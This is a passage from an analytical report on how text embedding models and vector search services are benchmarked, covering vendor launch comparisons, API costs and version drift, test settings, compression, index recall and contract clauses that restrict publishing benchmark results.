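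Until July 2026, a company that needed a commercial licence had to accept a lower score on this dataset. The best commercially licensed model in the test, Google's, scored 2.31 points below NV-Embed-v2 (95% interval 0.91 to 3.71). Sanchez and Dehnad call this gap the "commercial tax". Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, released on July 16, closed it. There was almost no gap in the pilot on 2WikiMultihopQA, so the size of the "tax" depends heavily on the questions.

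Embedding a corpus once through an API is cheap. At list prices, embedding the MuSiQue passages costs between 3 cents with text-embedding-3-small and 19 cents with gemini-embedding-001. Embedding 10 gigabytes of text costs $46 to $346 at standard rates, and a company pays again whenever it changes models or splits its documents differently.

Sanchez and Dehnad put the cost of the downloadable models at "$0, forever", which counts only fees paid to a provider. They price a suitable computer at $4,699, but add that a graphics card costing under $1,000 could run an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. If embedding 10 gigabytes through an API costs $346, a company would have to do it three times to spend $1,000 and 14 times to spend $4,699. If it costs $46, the company would have to do it 22 times to spend $1,000 and 103 times to spend $4,699. Electricity and staff time would raise these numbers,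 so an API may well be cheaper for a small collection that seldom changes.

Other parts of a search system can cost much more than the embeddings. Some systems use a language model to build a graph of facts from the corpus before any search. Sanchez and Dehnad estimate that building this graph for a terabyte of text would cost from $296,000 to $4.6 million, compared with $5,200 to $39,300 for API embeddings. These estimates are rough because they scale costs in proportion to corpus size from MuSiQue, a corpus of under 6 megabytes. Only two of the five system papers they checked report the cost of indexing in dollars.

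### Which version was tested?

Testing a model through an API relies on what Chung and colleagues call a "trust assumption" that the company keeps serving the same version. MTEB records a revision for each model, but for an API this may carry no information. A Hugging Face copy of the model list for MTEB Arena, a related site, gives models from Google, OpenAI and Cohere the same revision, "1".

Sanchez and Dehnad ran their models twice. NV-Embed-v2, which they ran on their own hardware, got the same score on each of the 1,000 questions both times. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 60.02 to 59.48. Both runs used the same questions, so the drop isn't sampling error. OpenAI may have changed the model, or its servers may produce slightly different vectors from one run to the next, and a customer can't tell which. Other hosted models were stable, and Google's score didn't change.

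A company can also withdraw a model. Google announced in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* that text-embedding-004 would leave the Gemini API on January 14, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, it is due to be retired from Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, on April 1, 2027. After that, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat a test of it.

*Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Cirillo, Desiato and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Google Embeddings 2" beat five open-weight models on every task. The name suggests Gemini Embedding 2, Google's current model, but the paper lists the version as text-embedding-004, with vectors of 768 numbers and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* gives that model a different code, gemini-embedding-2, with vectors of up to 3,072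 numbers and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

If the paper's list is correct, Cirillo and colleagues tested text-embedding-004, which Google released in May 2024. The MTEB Arena list supports this, since it shows the same vector length and token limit for the model as the paper does. It also shows an MTEB average of 66.31 and a retrieval average of 55.7, the same scores that Google's researchers reported for Gecko. The paper's results therefore probably describe a version of Gecko and provide no evidence about Gemini Embedding 2.

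*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* reports the same measurements under yet another name for the commercial model, "T3EM (Text 3 Embedding Model)". It lists an average nDCG@10 of 0.638 and a median response time of 231.6 milliseconds, and every score, response time and price matches the earlier paper. Two separate tests over the internet wouldn't agree to a tenth of a millisecond, so both papers report the same set of results. A reader could easily mistake it for two sets, and could mistake "Text 3" for OpenAI's text-embedding-3.

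The paper's averages also don't cover the same datasets for every model. BGE-M3 couldn't run on TREC-COVID because of a technical fault, so its average covers three datasets instead of four. Cirillo and colleagues report that BGE-M3 trails multilingual-e5-large by 0.109. On the three datasets that both models completed, the gap shrinks to 0.058 because TREC-COVID was one of the easier datasets for multilingual-e5-large.

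The Google model's lead over multilingual-e5-large on TREC-COVID, 0.799 against 0.702, has been attributed to its longer input limit, since multilingual-e5-large ignores everything after 512 tokens. But TREC-COVID's documents average only 161 words, so most should fit within 512 tokens. Cutting the Google model's input to the same length would have tested the explanation directly.

### Identical settings or recommended settings?

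A fair test can mean giving every model the same input, without instructions, and the same vector length and token limit, or it can mean running each model as its developer recommends. These approaches measure different things, and the choice between them can change which model scores highest.

Whether NV-Embed-v2 beats Google's model on MuSiQue depends on whether it is given an instruction. NV-Embed-v2 scores 69.55 with one and 66.90 without, while Google's model scores 67.24. Even if an evaluator leaves out instructions for every model, Google's API still processes queries and documents differently, because the customer has declared which is which. The evaluator could switch this off by declaring everything a document, but Google's documentation advises against using the model that way. In either case, nobody outside the company can check what the API adds to the text, so the models may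 be tested under different conditions even when their settings look identical.

Identical settings are most useful for isolating a cause. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model scores higher because it accepts longer texts should cut every model's input to the same length. Identical settings also suit companies that have a fixed storage limit or whose existing software can't add instructions, because a model that needs special handling is worse for them.

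For most people choosing a model, recommended settings are the better test, because those are the settings they would use. But developers don't all put the same effort into their recommendations. One may publish an instruction tuned on the benchmark itself, while another publishes none. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that bge-large could move up two places when it alone was given the best of many instructions. *HAKARI-Bench* limits this by following each model's documentation but allowing at most one prompt for queries and one for documents. Tateno acknowledges that this limit disadvantages models that expect a different instruction for each task.

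An evaluator can combine the two ideas by separating the task from the model. The passages, titles, queries, labels and search method belong to the task and should be identical for every model. Prefixes, query modes and rescaling belong to the model and should follow its documentation. If the evaluator wants to try different instructions, each model should get the same number of attempts, on queries that don't count towards the final score. Sanchez and Dehnad met the first two conditions but not the third. Meeting it would have required more API calls, but embedding another thousand short questions costs less than a cent at these prices.

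## What do comparisons published by model vendors show?

When a company launches an embedding model, it usually publishes a comparison that its own model wins. Such a comparison is fair evidence that the model is competitive but poor evidence of how far it leads, because the company chose the rivals, datasets and settings. In January 2026 MongoDB, the database company that owns Voyage AI, launched voyage-4-large and reported a 14.05% lead over OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Figures MongoDB published in June imply a lead of about 28% over the same OpenAI model.

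### Five launches

The June figures come from MongoDB's *voyage-context-4* (2026), the launch post for a model that uses the whole document as context when it embeds a passage. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current proprietary model, which handles images, sound and video as well as text. The table below also covers Cohere's *Introducing Embed 4* (2025), OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) and NVIDIA's model card for the open-weight Nemotron-3-Embed-8B (2026).

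| Model | Datasets | Public? | Rivals | Settings | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | MTEB (multilingual and code), CoIR, image and video sets | Yes | For text: Google's previous model, Amazon Nova, voyage-3.5, voyage-code-3 | Up to 3,072 numbers; some rivals' scores are their makers' own | Averages by type of task |
| voyage-context-4 | 39 retrieval datasets in eight domains | At least some | Three other Voyage models, Cohere Embed v4, text-embedding-3-large | One vector per document; lengths not given | Score for each dataset |
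| Cohere Embed 4 | Business documents, by industry and language | Some public, some proprietary | Include ColQwen and text-only models | Another model turned PDFs into text for text-only rivals | Averages by industry and language |
| text-embedding-3 | MIRACL, MTEB | Yes | OpenAI's previous model | Full length, and 256 numbers on MTEB | Two averages |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | RTEB | Open half only | All models on the leaderboard | Prefixes for queries and passages; 4,096 numbers | Leaderboard position |

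Anyone can download the code for MTEB and RTEB, so readers can at least partly check the claims by Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA. MongoDB and Cohere used their own selections of data, and their posts include neither the evaluation code nor scores for individual queries.

### Missing and outdated rivals

Shanbhogue and colleagues write that Gemini Embedding 2 leads on multilingual text, "surpassing existing models on the leaderboard". Its mean on MTEB's multilingual benchmark is 69.9, but the open-weight Qwen3-Embedding-8B, released in 2025, has a mean of 70.58 in the leaderboard figures that Myntti and colleagues list. The claim about the leaderboard is therefore wrong, at least by mean score. The numbers in Google's table may all be correct, but readers can't see from it that an open-weight model scored higher, because it includes no open-weight text models. Google was more careful in July 2025,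 when it stated that it was comparing its previous model only with proprietary ones.

Google's text comparison includes voyage-3.5 but not Voyage 4, which had come out about eight weeks before *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced Google's model on March 10. MongoDB's June comparison leaves out Gemini Embedding 2, so a buyer who reads both still doesn't know which company's current model is better.

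A comparison with an older model can still be fair. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large dates from January 2024, but OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still lists it among the company's newest embedding models, so MongoDB did test the best that OpenAI offers. Limiting which models are compared can also help readers if the limit matches a real need. Schechter Vera and colleagues compare EmbeddingGemma 2 only with models that have under a billion parameters, which is useful to someone with modest hardware, and they list each model's size and vector length.

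### The effect of the datasets

MongoDB reports that voyage-context-4 beats voyage-4-large by 0.45%, voyage-3-large by 3.29%, Cohere Embed v4 by 10.73% and text-embedding-3-large by 28.80%. If these are relative differences, as seems likely, dividing them gives approximate leads for the other pairs. For voyage-4-large over OpenAI's model, for example, 1.2880/1.0045 = 1.28. The same calculation for three older models allows a comparison with the January averages on RTEB, a benchmark that itself has ties to Voyage AI:

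| Lead | MongoDB's 39 datasets | RTEB, open | RTEB, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large over Cohere Embed v4 | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| voyage-3-large over text-embedding-3-large | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| Cohere Embed v4 over text-embedding-3-large | 16% | 7% | 11% |

The order of the models is the same in all three columns, but the size of a lead can double or triple depending on the datasets. OpenAI's model does particularly badly on MongoDB's selection. MongoDB didn't necessarily pick the datasets for that reason, since its customers may care about subjects where that model is weak.

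A test by Voyage's competitor ZeroEntropy gives different leads again. *zembed-1 vs voyage-4* uses 22 datasets and ranks ZeroEntropy's own model first. It also puts voyage-4 ahead of the models from Cohere and OpenAI by roughly 5% to 7% or more. Voyage's lead over those models is more convincing than ZeroEntropy's first place, because ZeroEntropy had no reason to favor Voyage.

Public datasets avoid the problem of hand-picked data, but companies can train on them. NVIDIA claimed the top result on RTEB's multilingual leaderboard as of July 16, 2026. Its listed training data includes MIRACL, a reduced version of which is one of RTEB's open datasets, and TAT-QA, the source of one of RTEB's private datasets. The list also includes WinoGrande and SpartQA, reasoning puzzles that MTEB counts as retrieval. NVIDIA seems more likely to have included them because of the benchmark than because customers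 search for anything similar. Readers know about this overlap only because NVIDIA disclosed it, and the model may well be excellent anyway.

### What goes into an average?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2*, the product page, gives one multilingual text score per model, 69.9 for Gemini and 58.5 for voyage-3.5. The technical report breaks this gap down by type of task:

| Type of task | Gemini Embedding 2 | voyage-3.5 | Gap |
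|---|---|---|---|
| Matching translated sentences | 85.4 | 60.5 | 24.9 |
| Classification | 73.1 | 58.5 | 14.6 |
| Clustering | 55.3 | 45.9 | 9.4 |
| Retrieval | 70.0 | 64.0 | 6.0 |
| Reranking | 69.0 | 64.2 | 4.8 |
| Retrieval with detailed instructions | 2.9 | 6.5 | −3.6 |
| **All tasks** | **69.9** | **58.5** | **11.4** |

For someone choosing a model for search, the relevant gap is the 6-point one, about half the advertised gap. Given how many tasks of each type the multilingual benchmark has, classification and translation matching together account for over 60% of the overall gap, and retrieval accounts for about 7%.

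A single dataset can also account for much of the gain in an average score. On MTEB's code benchmark, which has 12 tasks, Google's score rose from 76.0 for the previous model to 84.0. Shanbhogue and colleagues also report that, in an experiment, training on synthetic data raised the score on one of these tasks, CodeFeedbackMT, from 57.9 to 92.3. The previous model had scored 56.3 on it. If the released model did as well as the experimental one, this task alone added (92.3 − 56.3)/12 = 3 points to the average, more than a third of the total improvement. A programmer whose searches don't resemble CodeFeedbackMT should expect much less than an 8-point gain.

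### Settings, vector lengths and intervals

Settings can favour the company that runs the test. Some models in Cohere's comparison on PDFs and slides could read only text, so Cohere first had another model convert the files to text. This was reasonable, but it made the rivals' scores depend on a converter that Cohere had chosen.

Vector length affects storage as well as quality. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B's full vectors have 4,096 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, 10 million passages take up 164 gigabytes, compared with 41 for a model with 1,024 numbers. RTEB's ranking doesn't adjust for this difference. NVIDIA's model also works with shortened vectors, so a comparison at equal storage would be easy to run. OpenAI reported a similar test, in which text-embedding-3-large, shortened to 256 numbers, still beat its predecessor's 1,536-number vectors on MTEB, a stronger result than a win at equal length.

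The missing intervals matter most for small leads. On the strength of its 0.45% lead over voyage-4-large, MongoDB calls voyage-context-4 its strongest embedding model to date. It led in five of the eight domains. If the two models were equally good and each domain were a coin toss, one given model would win at least five of the eight with probability

$$\frac{56+28+8+1}{2^8}=\frac{93}{256}\approx 36\%.$$

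This is a crude test because it ignores the size of each win. MongoDB deserves credit for publishing a spreadsheet of scores for each dataset, which would allow a better test. But the five wins alone are hardly evidence that the newer model is better at ordinary search.

### Reporting the best of several versions

A company can also gain points by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose every version has a true score of 60, and luck moves the measured score to 59 or 61 with equal probability. A company that tests one version will report 60 on average. With two versions there are four equally likely outcomes, and the better score is 61 in three of them:

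$$\frac{61+61+61+59}{4}=60.5$$

If a company tests five equally good versions of a model and reports the best score, it reports 59 only when all five are unlucky, which has a probability of 1/32. Otherwise it reports 61, so the average reported score is 60.94.

Real luck isn't limited to one point either way. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ equally good versions scores on average $c_N\sigma$ too high, where $c_N$ grows slowly with $N$. The table assumes, as in earlier examples, that the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.25 per query. The last three columns are in points:

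| Versions tested | $c_N$ | One dataset, 50 queries | One dataset, 1,000 queries | 39 datasets, 1,000 queries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.18 |

Luck of this kind can decide the result of a small test but hardly matters on a large suite. Fitting a model to the suite during development may matter more. Google's team tuned its training batch size for each task to improve results on the corresponding evaluations, and tried different ways of averaging several trained versions into one. MongoDB scored a series of experimental models on the evaluation suite it had introduced with Voyage 3.5. Both are normal ways to develop a model, but outsiders can't tell how many points they add to a model's score.

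### Selective disclosure on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective disclosure concerns chatbots. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before its Llama 4 release. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best result inflates a company's scores, and that only a few companies had done this extensively. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta.

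The Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing before release was public and that any developer could submit several models. They also objected to treating variants as equally good, arguing that a developer who picks the top-scoring one is mostly picking a better model. They said they publish scores only for models that a company releases, and that new votes keep arriving after the release.

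The last point applies to the Arena, where new votes gradually correct for a lucky start. A fixed embedding benchmark keeps the same queries, so a lucky score persists. The 27 variants are evidence about chatbots, though, and nobody seems to have counted how many unpublished versions of any embedding model were tested before its launch score was published.

### What can vendors test that outsiders can't?

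Vendors know what kinds of documents their customers search. Cohere, for example, says Embed 4 is meant for documents such as investor presentations, clinical trial reports, repair guides and scanned insurance invoices. Public benchmarks contain few documents like these, so a vendor's own test can cover material that they mostly leave out. Keeping that test private also prevents rivals from training on it.

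Vendors can also afford larger tests than most volunteers and academic researchers. MongoDB ran six models on 39 datasets.

A model's vendor can run some experiments that outsiders can't. Shanbhogue and colleagues at Google added the training data from two public video benchmarks to Gemini Embedding 2's training. The model's scores on those benchmarks rose from 68.2 to 76.1 and from 69.2 to 79.5, while its score on a third fell by 0.6. The experiment shows how much a benchmark's own training data can raise scores, though it tested video rather than text. The researchers report that they didn't train the released model on either dataset.

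### Do outside tests agree?

None of the five comparisons seems to have been fully rerun independently, but outside tests of some of the same models partly check them. In Sanchez and Dehnad's test, Nemotron-3-Embed-8B did as well as NVIDIA's claim suggests, tying with NV-Embed-v2 for first place on multi-step questions. NV-Embed-v2's score was the best of its four attempts, and using their average instead would increase Nemotron's lead from 0.24 points to 0.94. However, Nemotron had already trained on similar questions, because its training data includes HotpotQA, an earlier set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia.

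RTEB, like MongoDB, ranks voyage-3-large ahead of the Cohere and OpenAI models, but voyage-3.5 came last on Sanchez and Dehnad's questions.

Google's large gain on code search also didn't appear in Kapoor and Khan's test with faulty near-copies. Gemini Embedding 2 matched its predecessor when only the first result counted and did worse when the first three counted. The task was different from MTEB's code benchmark, so this doesn't contradict Google's score there, but it suggests that someone who already uses the older model for code should test both before paying to embed everything again.

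### What would make a launch comparison checkable?

A vendor could let outsiders check most of its comparison by publishing:

- The exact version of every model and the date of the test. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, dates NVIDIA's latest claim to the top RTEB result to November 30, 2026, so readers know when to stop relying on it.
- The prefixes, vector length, input limit and document conversion for each rival as well as for the vendor's own model.
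- How it chose the datasets, and which of them it used for training or for choosing between versions.
- The number of versions and settings it tried for each model.
- The evaluation code, and the first ten results and the score for every query.

The last item would help most, because readers could then calculate intervals, leave out datasets that don't resemble their own documents and look for relevant results that lack a label. The data would also fit in a small file, since six models tested on 39 datasets with 1,000 queries each produce 234,000 short lists of document numbers. If the documents are confidential, a vendor could publish the scores without the texts and let an outside evaluator run the test.

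Xie (2026) points out in *OpenEmbed* that the companies with the leading multimodal models don't release their full training data, recipes and code, even when they release the weights. OpenEmbed, a family of models for text and images, comes with all of these, including 51 million training pairs from 122 datasets. But its launch comparison relies on published benchmark results for the Google, Amazon and Voyage models, so any flaw in those results carries over.

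## Why is embedding search inside a database service hard to assess?

Several database companies now sell search in which the customer stores plain text and the service handles the rest. MongoDB advertises its service by citing its Voyage AI models' scores on benchmarks such as RTEB. But RTEB tests a model's vectors outside the database. The quality of search results also depends on how the service splits documents, compresses vectors and looks them up, and customers can see or change only some of this. Losing a few points at one of these stages can outweigh the difference between two good embedding models.

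### What customers can see and change

MongoDB's *How Automated Embedding Works* describes a typical service. When a customer adds a document, MongoDB sends the text of a chosen field to a Voyage AI model, stores the vector in a separate collection and updates the index. When a query arrives, the service embeds it with the same model or a compatible one and returns the documents with the closest vectors. Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, does much the same for semantic_text fields. Pinecone, which specialises in vector databases, offers indexes that embed text automatically, and OpenAI's vector stores search files that customers upload.

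The table draws on the documentation of all four, including Elastic's *Semantic text field type reference*, Pinecone's *Legacy integrated indexes (legacy Records API)* and OpenAI's *Retrieval*:

| Service | Splitting | Embedding model | Compression and index | Access to vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | None; one vector per text field | Choice of four Voyage AI models | Choice of vector length and four levels of compression | Customer can read them |
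| Elastic | Automatic, adjustable | Default depends on the version; customer can choose another | Compressed by default, adjustable | Customer can export them |
| Pinecone | Left to the customer | Customer chooses once and can't change it later | Automatic | Search returns text and scores, and accepts the customer's own query vector |
| OpenAI | Automatic, adjustable | Not named | Not described | Search returns passages and scores |

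Microsoft's Azure AI Search is more open than these. The customer assembles the process from a text-splitting step, an embedding model and a component that embeds queries, and can use a model they host themselves.

OpenAI used to specify both the embedding model and the vector length. *Assistants File Search*, the documentation for a product that was due to shut down in August 2026, lists text-embedding-3-large at 256 numbers, although the model's full vectors have 3,072. A customer who looked up the model's benchmark score would have found a score for vectors twelve times as long. The current guide doesn't name the model used for OpenAI's vector stores, so customers have no score to look up.

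Much of this is deliberate. Pinecone writes that its customers "do not want to become vector search experts" or choose algorithms. That is probably true of most of them, and a company without a search specialist may well get better results from the default settings than from its own. But the defaults also make it hard to work out why one service performs better than another.

### From a document to a stored vector

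The service first splits documents into passages. A single vector for a long document has to represent all its subjects, while a short passage can lose the heading that explained it. By default, OpenAI splits files into 800-token passages, each sharing 400 tokens with the next. A 2,000-token file becomes four passages, and any stretch of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. But two overlapping passages can take up two of the ten places in the default result list. Elastic instead scores each document by its best passage, which avoids duplicates but gives long documents more chances to match.

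*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* reports that retrieval quality stops improving once passages reach 32 tokens and drops sharply below about 16. OpenAI's default passage length is 800 tokens, 25 times as long. Both lengths could be right for different texts, because a contract clause needs more context than a one-line answer.

Text can also be lost at this stage. If an Elastic customer turns off splitting and a document exceeds the model's input limit, Elastic's own service cuts the text to fit. Some outside providers, such as OpenAI, may return an error instead, which is less convenient but easier to notice.

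The service may not use the embedding model that the customer expects. According to Elastic's *Set up and configure semantic_text fields*, hosted deployments on version 9.3 use ELSER by default, while version 9.4 and later use jina-embeddings-v5-text-small. ELSER produces weighted keywords instead of an ordinary embedding. An existing index keeps its old model after an upgrade, but new indexes get the new one, and a single search can cover both. ELSER's scores typically range from 0 to above 10 and Jina's from 0 to 1. A poor ELSER match with a score of 3 therefore ranks above an excellent Jina match with 0.95, without any error. Elastic advises customers to name the model explicitly, or to rescale the scores if they must search both kinds of index together.

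InfoQ (2026) reports that the Voyage 4 models share one vector space, so a MongoDB customer can embed documents with voyage-4-large and queries with a cheaper model. MongoDB charges from $0.02 to $0.12 per million tokens, depending on the model. A benchmark score for either model alone doesn't measure how well the two work together.

Database services can also compress the vectors. Elastic uses 16 bits per number by default instead of the usual 32, and MongoDB can reduce each number to 8 bits or a single bit. At one bit per number, 10 million vectors of 1,024 numbers take up 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 41 at 32 bits.

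The simplest one-bit method keeps only the sign of each number in a vector. Suppose a query has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and two documents have (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.99 and 0.35, but all the signs are positive, so after compression the two documents look equally close. With a thousand numbers per vector, exact ties are rare, but compression still loses small differences in similarity. MongoDB's "binary" setting therefore rescores the top results more precisely, while "binaryNoRescore" skips this step. Rescoring can correct the order of the candidates, but it can't bring back a document that compression pushed off the list.

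*HAKARI-Bench* tests compression using only simple methods. Elastic's default one-bit method adds correction terms, and Pinecone uses product quantization, which replaces each section of a vector with the nearest of a small set of typical values. The losses in *HAKARI-Bench* show how sensitive a model is to compression, but customers of either company may see smaller losses.

### From a query to a list of results

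The service may reword a query before computing its vector. OpenAI offers automatic rewriting, which in OpenAI's example turns a request for the height of the main office building into "primary office building height". Dropping the polite phrases probably helps, but replacing "main" with "primary" could hurt if the documents say "main building". The response includes the rewritten query, so customers can at least check it.

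The service then searches an approximate index. Elastic's default is a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search moves through the graph towards the query and never looks at most of the corpus. Pinecone's method depends on how much data there is. It stores vectors in files and merges small files into larger ones in the background. Pinecone describes four ways of searching them:

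| Where the vectors are | Search method |
|---|---|
| Newest writes, up to about 10,000 vectors | Exact comparison with every vector |
| Small files, up to about 10,000 | One bit per number, after a rotation of the vectors |
| Medium files, about 10,000 to 100,000 | Product quantization |
| Large files, over about 100,000 | Vectors grouped into clusters, of which the search scans only the most relevant |

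Using different search methods for small and large collections is sensible engineering, but it limits what a pilot can show. If a company tries Pinecone with 5,000 passages and then loads 5 million, the search method will change, and the results may be better or worse than in the pilot.

Filters can remove far more results than the index does, and a benchmark without filters won't show this. Suppose a shopper searches for T-shirts and wants only green ones, and one shirt in ten is green. A service that applies the filter first returns the ten closest green shirts, but one that finds the ten closest shirts and then filters them returns about one on average. Pinecone's *Architecture* describes filtering first, and Elastic usually does the same. But in Elastic's query language, a filter that uses certain functions, such as one that converts the colour to lower case before comparing it, runs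 after the search.

Many services can also combine vector search with keyword search. OpenAI uses reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and adds up a contribution from each ranking. *HAKARI-Bench* uses the same method to build its candidate lists, with this formula:

$$\mathrm{score}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{100+\mathrm{rank}_i(d)}$$

A document that vector search ranks first and keyword search doesn't return scores 1/101 = 0.0099. A document that both searches rank 50th scores 2/150 = 0.0133, so it ranks higher. Combining the rankings can therefore raise a document with a product code that the embedding model misses, but it can also push a perfect paraphrase down the results. OpenAI lets customers weight the two rankings. Pinecone says each search in its current type of index ranks by one kind of score, so customers who want to combine scores must do so in their own code.

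A reranker may then reorder the results. In one of Pinecone's examples, the search retrieves 50 candidates and the reranker keeps the best five. Reranking can improve results a lot, as it did on the memory benchmark, but it can't restore anything an earlier stage lost. The 100 candidates that *HAKARI-Bench* gives its rerankers contain about 87% of the relevant documents on average, partly because some queries have more than 100 relevant documents. Reranking also makes embedding models harder to tell apart, because two models that retrieve the same 50 candidates in different orders will end up with the same final five.

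### How much can the index lose?

The word "recall" has a second meaning here. The recall of an index is the share of the truly closest vectors that it finds, whether or not they belong to relevant documents. If exact search would find 80% of the relevant documents and the index returns 95% of the true neighbours, and if its misses fall evenly on relevant and irrelevant documents, then

$$0.80\times 0.95=0.76.$$

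The system finds 76% of the relevant documents, 4 points less than the 80% it would find with exact search. That loss is about as large as the 4.1-point gap between OpenAI's large and small embedding models in Sanchez and Dehnad's test. Differences between indexes can also reverse the order of two models. A model that finds 78% with exact search finds 77.2% in an index that returns 99% of the neighbours, which is more than the 76% the better model finds in the worse index.

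The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the index misses relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rate. Suppose 100 queries have one relevant document each, and exact search places 80 of those documents in the first ten results. If the index finds 95% of the 1,000 documents in the result lists, it misses 50. Even losses would include four of the 80 relevant documents, reducing recall to 76%. Recall would stay at 80% if the index missed only irrelevant documents, and fall to 30% if it missed only relevant ones. Neither extreme is likely, but the 95% figure alone doesn't rule them out. The index also fills each gap with the next closest document it can find, which will sometimes be relevant and make up for part of the loss.

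Misses may also be concentrated in a few queries. When an index searches only some clusters, a query can lose several of its best matches at once if they lie in a skipped cluster. An average recall of 95% could mean that most queries lose nothing and a few lose nearly everything, so the worst queries are worth checking as well as the average.

### Speed benchmarks

ANN-Benchmarks and VectorDBBench are the best-known comparisons of vector search, but they don't measure relevance. ANN-Benchmarks, an open-source project by Erik Bernhardsson, Martin Aumüller and Alexander Faithfull, runs search algorithms on ready-made sets of vectors and plots queries per second against the share of true nearest neighbours found. VectorDBBench comes from Zilliz, the company behind the vector database Milvus, and tests whole databases, including Zilliz's own cloud service and its competitors. Zilliz has an interest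 in the results, but the code is public and anyone can rerun the tests.

In both cases, the correct answer is whatever exact search returns. Suppose an embedding model is so poor that a football report is the closest match to a question about ethanol. An index is then scored as correct if it returns the football report and marked down if it returns a chemistry article instead. Relevance benchmarks such as MTEB and *HAKARI-Bench* compare the query with every document, so their scores don't show how much accuracy is lost by using an index. They also don't rank databases by speed.

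Multiplying a relevance score from one benchmark by an index score from another gives only a rough estimate. The number of neighbours an index finds depends on the vectors, and a speed benchmark may have used vectors of images or single words. It also depends on the index settings, because most indexes can find more neighbours by searching longer. A vendor could truthfully quote its speed at one setting and its accuracy at another.

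### Contracts that restrict publication

Some contracts limit what customers may publish about their tests. Database engineers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after the researcher David DeWitt. Pinecone's Services Agreement forbids customers to "disclose the results of any benchmark test" of the service to a third party without Pinecone's written approval. It also forbids "competitive benchmarking", which apparently means benchmarking by rival companies. This agreement may not cover new customers, because Pinecone's legal page now lists a Master Subscription Agreement.

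Under MongoDB's *Customer Agreement*, customers may not "publicly disseminate performance information about or analysis of the Software". The clause explicitly mentions benchmark results, and it is broad enough that it probably covers relevance as well as speed. The November 2023 *Customer Agreement* has nearly the same clause. The agreement covers software that customers run themselves. MongoDB's cloud services have separate terms, which MongoDB (2026) last updated on January 15, so cloud customers would need to check those instead.

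Google may have a similar rule for its Cloud Spanner database. In a forum post titled *DeWitt Clause*, a user reads Google's service terms as requiring written consent before anyone publishes benchmark results for the database, but adds that this isn't a lawyer's opinion.

Vendors reasonably worry about unauthorised tests, because an outsider who overlooks a setting can make a product look worse than it is, as happened to the BGE models on MTEB. Requiring testers to publish their settings would address this, whereas a right of approval also lets the vendor block accurate results it dislikes. The clauses quoted here mostly restrict publication, so a customer can usually still test a service for its own use. But other buyers can't see those results, and the ones they can see come disproportionately from vendors.

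### What can an outsider still test?

The most useful test for a buyer covers the whole service. The evaluator loads the same documents into each candidate service, sends the same queries and scores the results with the same labels. This shows which service works best on those documents, but not why. If a service returns passages, the evaluator has to match each one to its source document and remove duplicates before scoring.

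The test shouldn't start until the service has processed every document. MongoDB warns that the first round of embedding can take several hours for a large collection, and Pinecone, in its guide to its older indexes, advises allowing for a delay before searching new records. Checking the number of indexed documents is an easy precaution, but one of Elastic's counts includes every passage as a separate document, so it can match or exceed the expected total even when documents are missing.

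Temporary faults can also distort a score. On August 3, 2026, MongoDB's *Elevated errors on VoyageAI APIs* (2026) reported a rise in server errors that affected the embedding and reranking models. The company posted a fix 15 minutes later. If a test had run during that time and counted failed queries as empty results, each one would have scored zero. Recording errors separately and repeating the failed queries avoids this.

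#### Exact search on the same vectors

An evaluator can measure how much compression and the index degrade search results by exporting the vectors and comparing each query with all of them. Elastic's *Search and retrieve semantic_text fields* explains how to export the stored vectors and their passages. MongoDB keeps its vectors in an internal collection that customers can read but shouldn't edit. Those vectors may already be compressed, so comparing against the original values requires an index with the uncompressed "float" setting.

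The evaluator also needs vectors for the queries. MongoDB sells the Voyage models through a separate API, which can supply these vectors. Pinecone's integrated indexes accept a precomputed query vector, and one of the models they offer, multilingual-e5-large, is open-weight. A customer can therefore run that model locally, compute exact results and compare them with Pinecone's, provided that both use the same prefixes.

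An exact search comparing 1,000 queries with a million vectors of 1,024 numbers takes about a trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The vectors occupy about 4 gigabytes. The index's recall is the share of the exact results that also appear in the service's results, and a company can calculate it before anyone has judged any documents. Scoring both lists with relevance labels then shows how much of the loss matters to users. This test isn't possible for a service that reveals neither its vectors nor its model, such as OpenAI's vector stores.

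#### Changing one stage at a time

Elastic lets customers separate the effect of compression from that of the index. Its default for embedding models, bbq_hnsw, searches one-bit vectors with a graph. Elastic also offers bbq_flat, which compares the query with every one-bit vector. Together with exact search on exported vectors, this gives three results:

| Search | Compression | Index |
|---|---|---|
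| Exact search on exported vectors | Little or none | None |
| bbq_flat | One bit per number | None |
| bbq_hnsw | One bit per number | Graph |

Compression causes most of the difference between the first two rows, and the graph causes the difference between the last two. MongoDB customers can measure the effect of rescoring by comparing "binary" with "binaryNoRescore". OpenAI customers can switch query rewriting on and off or change the weight of keyword search, and customers using Pinecone's older indexes can switch off the reranker.

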